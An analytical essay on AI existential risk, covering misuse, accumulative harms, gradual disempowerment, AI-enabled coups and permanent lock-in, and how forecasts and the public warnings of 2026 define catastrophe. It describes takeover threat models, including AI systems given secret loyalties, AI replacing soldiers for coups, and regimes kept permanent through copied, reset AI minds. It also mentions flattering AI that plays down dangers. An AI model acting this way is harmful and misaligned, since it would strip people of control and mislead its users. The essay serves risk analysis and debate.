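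A speaker in *Why They Disagree* argues that AI adds nothing meaningful to ordinary sources of information, which looks doubtful given the virology result. The speaker also argues that even capable groups avoid biological weapons because they couldn't protect themselves. That is a good reason to expect restraint from governments and most terrorists, but not from someone who doesn't mind dying.

Even that person would find it very hard to kill everyone. They might release a pathogen and die of it themselves, leaving nobody to seek out the communities that had isolated themselves. A successful attack would likely lead to something like Case B, or a larger version of it. Extinction would probably take repeated attacks, or a second disaster before the survivors had recovered, a danger that RAND also mentions.

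The weight we give misuse therefore depends on whether we count future generations. Suppose Case B has a 1% chance of happening and Case D a 0.01% chance. Case B then accounts for 4 million expected deaths and Case D for about 800,000, so misuse is the larger risk to people alive today. If we also count future generations, and humanity would otherwise last a million years, the lives lost in Case B are only 0.0004% of all future lives. Extinction in Case D is then about 2,500 times as large a risk, even though it is much less likely.

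## Gradual disempowerment and permanent rule

Some researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any single event as large as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Small harms might wear society down until it collapsed, or people might slowly lose influence because nobody needed them any more. A few rulers might also use AI to make themselves impossible to remove. Almost everyone could still be alive when the loss became permanent, so death tolls would be a poor warning sign.

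### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh thinks the field has concentrated on decisive risks. Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that together are bad enough.

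Her account of how small harms interact comes from systems analysis, the study of how trouble in one part of a network spreads to others. A fault in one AI model can corrupt data that other models rely on, so the error grows as it spreads. Some effects also reinforce themselves. If a government expands surveillance and citizens resist, the government may respond with still more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

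Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts, criminals steal people's identities by hacking smart appliances, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Civilisation survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation have left them too suspicious of one another to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

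The attack is like Case A, the regional power cut, on a far larger scale. The region in Case A can get help from the rest of the world, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario nobody can help. This explains how a crisis could become global, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild over the following decades.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a larger disaster, but the scenario is existential only if humanity could not recover, and she gives much less evidence for that. Economies and supply chains recovered from Covid-19, and Rodriguez's estimates suggest that humanity could survive far worse than blackouts and regional wars.

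Accumulating harms might produce only a series of recoverable crises. Suppose that society has a resilience of 100 points and each crisis removes 10. If people restore all 10 before the next crisis, they can continue indefinitely. If they restore only 8, resilience falls to 40 after thirty crises, and society can no longer survive a 50-point shock that it could have survived at the start. People might also restore 12, because they learn from each crisis what to fix. Kasirzadeh's graph of the accumulative path allows for partial recoveries, but the trend is towards fragility.

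In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a reason to think people might not repair the damage in time. She calls this kind of risk "aggregative" and models it on financial crises. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until reserves were so low that a shock could bring it down. If AI weakens society in the same way, we can't count on a small accident to frighten governments into acting.

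She also points out that people can miss the danger when they look at decisions one at a time. If a thousand uses of AI each add a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is nearly 10%, but a regulator who judged each use separately might reasonably approve them all.

The financial analogy supports only part of the accumulative hypothesis. It shows that resilience can decline without anyone noticing, but the banking system survived the crisis of 2008, and central banks now use stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh would like similar tests for social systems. Such tests might find that society was taking longer and longer to recover from similar shocks, which would show growing fragility but not how close society was to a collapse it couldn't reverse. Kasirzadeh lists finding such warning signals as an open question.

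### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future that does not require anything to collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems depend on human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive and reasonably content. They think we underestimate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

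Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper, consumer spending was about 70% of US output, and workers had received about 60% of output for over a century. If AI could do nearly all the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages. Unless somebody redistributed income, firms would have much less reason to produce what ordinary people need.

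States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough may face unpaid taxes, or police who refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues draw a parallel with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could give any government this kind of income, and AI could also staff its security forces.

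Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined the communities adopting it usually died out with them. If AI systems produced and passed on most culture, a harmful ideology could keep spreading no matter how badly its human followers fared.

None of this requires an AI that wants power or a person who plans the outcome. A firm that keeps humans in charge of decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits its use of AI may fall behind its rivals. People will also have less reason to spend years learning a skill if they expect AI to make it worthless. Government can't easily make up for the influence people lose in the economy, either. If it taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would be safe from poverty but would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

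Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people control 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems control 1%, and the human share of the wealth grows in value by 3% a year while the AI share grows by 10%. After a century, people would be 19 times as rich but control only 12% of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains that keep them alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from job losses to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI was already in wide use, through managing its spread and meeting people's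 needs.

Kulveit and colleagues call the result existential for two reasons. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, since people might lose the resources they need to live. Relative disempowerment could leave everyone comfortable, but humanity would lose the ability to direct resources towards its own ends, which they consider an enormous loss of potential. This second outcome is close to Case C, the takeover in which nobody dies, and raises the same dispute about how good life under such rule would be.

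Gradual disempowerment counts as an existential risk only if the loss of human influence is permanent. A temporary loss, even a worldwide one, would be a political problem like many others. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be permanent because people would lose the means of reversing it at the same time. Strikes would stop working once employers didn't need workers, as would revolts once governments could predict and prevent them.

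### Would everyone lose power?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that the process would disempower everyone, because people own the world's capital. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are still human and can use AI to invest it. In the example above, people's share fell only because AI wealth grew faster than theirs. If both grew at the same rate, people would keep their 99% forever, though a small minority might own nearly all of it.

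Davidson therefore thinks that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. If AI is truthful and does what its users want, the heads of governments and AI companies can ask it whether they are about to lose control. They are few enough to make a deal to prevent this, and they have strong reasons to do so. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

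A defender of the gradual disempowerment thesis can answer that owning something isn't the same as controlling it. The British government still acts in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide what it does. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting out with much of the wealth. These examples show that people can keep formal power after losing real control. But British kings lost control partly through civil war and revolution, which they must have noticed, and both the kings and the aristocrats lost power to other people.

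Davidson also sketches a version that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, many companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but do flatter their users. Warnings about long-term dangers are available, but most people come to prefer systems that play those dangers down, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. People who insist on truthful AI gradually lose ground.

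Another objection is that people could fix the problems as they appeared. Gradual change gives them time to study what is going wrong, and Davidson expects powerful AI to help. This argument is good for the early stages, but it is weaker if harm stays hidden while people's ability to respond declines, as happened with bank reserves.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that could stop it. His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who won rules on AI by striking in 2023. He adds that the professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also doubts that the United States,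 the European Union and China would all follow the same path, because their institutions are very different.

Whether disempowerment can be reversed depends heavily on differences between countries, because a society that kept human control could help others regain it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a society would become poorer and weaker than its competitors. The historical examples don't settle this. The Luddites show that people resist, but they didn't stop the machines, and the writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts.

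Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complex laws have become. They don't know where the tipping points are. Wages could be misleading, since in one model they rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. A more direct sign would be repeated failure to undo changes. If voters elected a government to remove AI from a public service, and the government found it couldn't do so without unacceptable expense or disruption, that would be much stronger evidence than a high level of automation.

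### Rulers whom nobody can remove

If Davidson is right that power would end up with a few people, those people might also take it deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that armies and governments later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use its advantage in strategy, hacking and weapons design.

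All three routes remove an old obstacle to coups, the need for cooperation from many people who might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union and failed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, an order that AI soldiers might have obeyed.

A successful coup is not an existential catastrophe if people can reverse it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could make rule permanent. They assume that AI can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and ask whether an institution could then pursue fixed goals for millions of years.

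First, the institution has to preserve its goals. It could store whole AI minds that understood those goals in detail and keep copies in many places. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a given period, independently of the others. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. The institution could repair the corrupted copies after each vote.

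The regime's AI officials also have to keep the same values. An AI that learns from experience might change its values, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting systems to a tested state, or running an untouched copy of the original to judge difficult cases. An extreme regime could ban any thinking that might change its values.

Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already dominates the world militarily and economically, so it can watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building rival weapons or AI. These steps would deal with most of the things that have ended regimes in the past:

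| What has ended regimes | How AI could prevent it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | It can't, unless the regime dominates the world | A rival survives or emerges |
| Death and succession | AI officials don't age or need heirs | Human rulers quarrel over who commands them |
| Coups and desertion | AI forces replace people who might switch sides | Hidden loyalties, or values that drift |
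| Popular revolt | Mass surveillance and overwhelming force | Rebels gain control of some AI systems |
| New technology and ideas | The regime adopts, controls or bans them | A change that its AI misjudges |

History is evidence against permanent rule. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. No government has come close to lasting a million years. But every past government relied on human supporters, so this record is weak evidence about how long a regime could last without them.

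The record is more useful as evidence of how many causes a permanent regime would have to remove. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If each of the five causes in the table has a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime lasts about 20 years on average. Removing four of the causes extends this to only 100 years. By the survival formula, a regime lasts for geological ages only if the fifth cause almost disappears as well.

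Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident about storing goals and defeating enemies, but less confident about keeping AI loyal indefinitely. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but can't rule out every source of drift. They argue mainly that permanent rule is feasible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky relied on a similar claim about lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he admits that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

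Stability isn't bad in itself, since the methods that could keep a regime in power could also protect democratic elections or basic rights. Permanent rule by a few people is existential only if it also deprives humanity of most of its future value, as with the AI rulers in Case C. A worldwide regime leaves no one outside it who could help, and if nothing can end its rule, people can never recover what it took from them.

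The loss of particular checks on power would be a sign that a point of no return was near. One bad sign would be a government that could police the country, run its ministries and fight a war without the consent of any large group of people. Another would be AI systems in the armed forces that no independent body could inspect for hidden loyalties. It would be worse still if the last serious foreign rival disappeared. But outsiders might not see the final step, as in Greaves's example of Secret lock-in.

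### The case that people will keep control

The best-known case against all these models is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent agents. They apply Kasirzadeh's distinction and take accumulative harms very seriously, including inequality, concentrated power and loss of trust, but think these are unlikely to be existential.

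A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains Narayanan and Kapoor's three stages with an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use it is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. This would give people time to notice harms and respond.

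They also expect people to stay in charge. As AI does more of the work, they think a growing share of human jobs will consist of directing and checking it, partly because businesses can't profit from unreliable systems. If so, the dependence of firms and governments on people, which Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing, would continue in a new form.

The argument about speed seems less important than the one about control. Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, and slow processes can be hard to reverse, as climate change shows. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Industrial Revolution, which brought terrible working conditions and later a political reaction against them. It is a fair example of people reducing a serious harm over time, but workers won many of the reforms because employers needed their labour and governments needed their support. The example therefore applies to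 AI only if employers and governments still need people.

AI has advanced quickly since the essay appeared, and the essay's critics have taken this as evidence against it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) repeats several earlier objections with another year of evidence. Thompson (2026) reviewed the dispute in May in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* and still treated it as the fundamental question about AI. New abilities count against anyone who expected AI to stay weak, but they are only indirect evidence about diffusion or control. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they found it strange that people had moved towards their view because one new model, GPT-5, was disappointing.

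Better evidence would come from firms that already use AI heavily. Suppose the people who supervise a company's AI systems went on strike. If the company had to stop work and negotiate, its owners would still need people, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If it ran just as well for months without the strikers, and this happened in one industry after another, strikes would be losing their force, and people would be losing one of their oldest ways to bring about change.

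## What probability estimates and public warnings mean by catastrophe

Gradual disempowerment is hard to forecast because people might never agree on whether it had happened. Researchers who collect forecasts of AI risk mostly ask about deaths, because these are easier to check. The answers depend heavily on how many deaths the question specifies.

### Two thresholds in one tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

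In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute published these median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
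| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Changing the threshold from catastrophe to extinction can change which danger looks worse. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. But they gave nuclear weapons only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

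Whether a forecast is about catastrophe or extinction also changes how far apart experts and superforecasters seem. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives the forecasts for all causes combined. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about twice the superforecasters' 9%. For extinction, the experts' figure was 6%, about six times the superforecasters' 1%.

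Neither definition covers Case C, the takeover in which nobody dies. Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century does cover such outcomes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3% in the table.

In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The institute also asked about the next thousand years, this time counting major falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Since the definition and the period both changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the higher estimates, but timing was clearly important. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force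 shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

The forecasters' record since 2022 doesn't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but AI did reach it. Across all the questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk.

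### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a survey in May and June 2026. One question set a much lower threshold by asking about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

At this threshold, the superforecasters are more pessimistic than the experts. They seem to expect serious harm from AI but to doubt that it will reach a tenth of humanity. Forecasters who were sceptical about the larger threshold in 2026 reasoned that smaller disasters might frighten governments into acting first.

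The institute asked for separate forecasts of an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity, under different speeds of AI progress. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in its rapid one AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. A forecast that doesn't state which scenario it assumes could therefore be off by a factor of five for a reader who assumes the other.

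### Why 21.5% and 3% can both be right

The Delphi study produced much higher numbers. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked experts for five-year forecasts, defining "catastrophic" as at least 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or authoritarian lock-in. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if governments and companies added no new safeguards. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%.

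The experts also considered a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. All the figures fell, but five risks stayed above 10%. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation).

The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, which is lower than these figures but doesn't necessarily contradict them. A disaster that kills a million people kills about one person in 8,000, so someone could consistently think that such a disaster is fairly likely within five years and that extinction is very unlikely this century.

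A fairer comparison uses forecasts for the same period. The tournament's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times higher. Saeri and colleagues point out that their definition is more lenient, with a threshold of 1 million deaths instead of 800 million. It also lets financial losses qualify on their own. Three years of AI progress also separate the two studies.

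Another difference is that the tournament figures are medians, or middle answers, while the Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. If five experts answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 91%, the median is 2% and the mean is 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a rough check on whether a looser definition could produce figures this high. Both its experts and its superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that a major AI harm event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by each group's estimate that such an event will ever happen gives a chance by 2031 of about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. These figures are close to the highest Delphi figures, even though they cover harm from any AI risk and the threshold is only 50 deaths. The Delphi experts therefore seem somewhat more pessimistic, unless they were also counting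 losses that build up over many events.

The 18 probabilities also can't be added up to show that a catastrophe is nearly certain, because the risks can overlap. For example, one AI-designed pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, that chance would be only 21.5%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

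The four invented cases show how much the definitions differ:

| Definition | A: power cut | B: pandemic | C: takeover, no deaths | D: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major harm event, 2026 survey | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Catastrophic, Delphi study | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophe, 2022 tournament | No | No | No | Yes, if fast enough |
| Extinction, 2022 tournament | No | No | No | Yes |

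Case B kills 400 million people, which is 400 times the Delphi threshold but half the tournament's 10% threshold. If it happened in 2029, the Delphi experts who had predicted a catastrophe would be right, and so would a tournament forecaster who had predicted none.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to the British radio station Gaydio, he also said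 that the risk from current models was low.

Samuel Marks, a third Anthropic researcher, used a broader phrase in a post he wrote in a personal capacity. He said AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years.

Hubinger's estimate conflicts with most of the forecasts above. He puts the chance that everyone dies within ten years above 10%, whereas the median expert in the 2026 survey put the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at only 5%, even assuming rapid progress. Different definitions can't explain this gap, because the outcome he describes is worse and his deadline is sooner. Either he knows something the other experts don't, or he weighs the same evidence very differently.

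For many other public estimates, it is hard to tell whether people disagree, because they often use "p(doom)", the probability of doom from AI, to mean different things. Axios explains that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) include Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction and the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave of things going "really, really badly". Hinton and Amodei could hold the same beliefs and still give these different numbers. Hinton himself says that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

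Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. His statement is easier to interpret than a p(doom) because it gives a condition and distinguishes losing control from mass death.

### Benthall's objections

Marks's phrase drew a sharp response from Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling how groups of people, companies and AI agents interact. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks which outcomes would count as similarly bad. He treats risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, and complains that the warnings specify none of the three properly.

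"Similarly bad" could reasonably include an unrecoverable collapse, a future full of suffering or the permanent loss of human control. Fortune (2026) uses a similar phrase to describe a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe outcomes. In the survey question, the alternative to extinction was permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.

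Still, Benthall has a point, because Marks didn't say which outcomes he had in mind. A reader can't tell whether Case C would count, and people who would hate to die may mind comfortable AI rule much less. Such answers are also unstable. In the survey, the figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI could lead to those outcomes.

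Benthall's second objection is that AI is usually not the direct hazard. If someone uses AI to design a virus, the virus kills people, and if an AI launches nuclear weapons, the bombs do. He finds it odd that people respond by worrying about AI instead of spending more on epidemiology or nuclear disarmament. He adds that AI researchers have no special knowledge of how deadly a virus could be.

This objection is strongest for disasters like Case B. Better disease surveillance and vaccines would help against an engineered pandemic whether or not the attacker used AI, and an epidemiologist is a better judge than Hubinger of how far the disease would spread. But a threat model covers the whole causal path, and people can intervene anywhere along it. If AI lets a thousand times as many people design a virus, restricting AI's help could prevent attacks that vaccines would only make less deadly.

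The objection is weaker for extinction. In RAND's pandemic case, an AI would have to keep acting after the virus had spread, so the AI is why the disaster continues. Gradual disempowerment may involve no virus or bomb. Benthall accepts that AI domination is a different kind of danger, but he thinks it calls for social scientists who study how groups dominate one another, and for research into how easily people could sabotage an AI's supplies of energy and parts.

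He also argues that AI may only bring the date forward, since people might later have invented anything an AI can invent. But the timing can matter a great deal. Suppose good defences against engineered viruses will take 15 years to build, and people could design such a virus in 20 years without AI but in 5 with it. With AI, an attack would be possible for ten years before the defences were ready. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the chance over those ten years is nearly 10%.

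### How audiences respond

Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios. Inside an AI company, "a 10% chance of doom" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. Most people heard that estimate as they would a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety that the next generation of planes had a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

Some critics worry that such warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about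 catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. They still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills. In the University of Zurich's account, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

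Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that existential warnings hadn't produced lasting public mobilisation. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern.

The reaction in September 2026 partly fits this account, though it may look like a counterexample. Fortune (2026) suggests that Coxon's post spread because the Hugging Face break-in had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong, and because they were already worried about jobs and data centres. Politicians responded quickly. The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger when he called for a new international treaty on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators. Neither response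 is the sustained public pressure that Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for.

### Crying wolf, and staying quiet

If researchers warn of extinction within a decade and it doesn't happen, people may ignore the next warning. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this has already happened to some extent, because people take not having died yet as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

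That inference is poor. Someone might be evenly split between thinking that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next decade and thinking that it has a 0.1% chance. If everyone survives the decade, their confidence in the first view should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was likely on both views. Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to test. If none of the 24 Delphi risks has caused close to a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030, the experts' figures will look too high, though we would learn much less about extinction.

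Vague words make the problem worse. Someone who predicts "catastrophe" can claim to have been right after a $100 billion cyberattack, and people who took the prediction to mean extinction may conclude that AI catastrophes are survivable.

People who are frightened may instead say too little. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public to sound sensible, and express more fear in private. Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. The public can't easily check either claim. A person who sincerely believes in a 10% chance of extinction should expect to be called wrong nine times out of ten, but the warning would still be worth giving if the precautions required sacrificing less than a tenth of what they might save.
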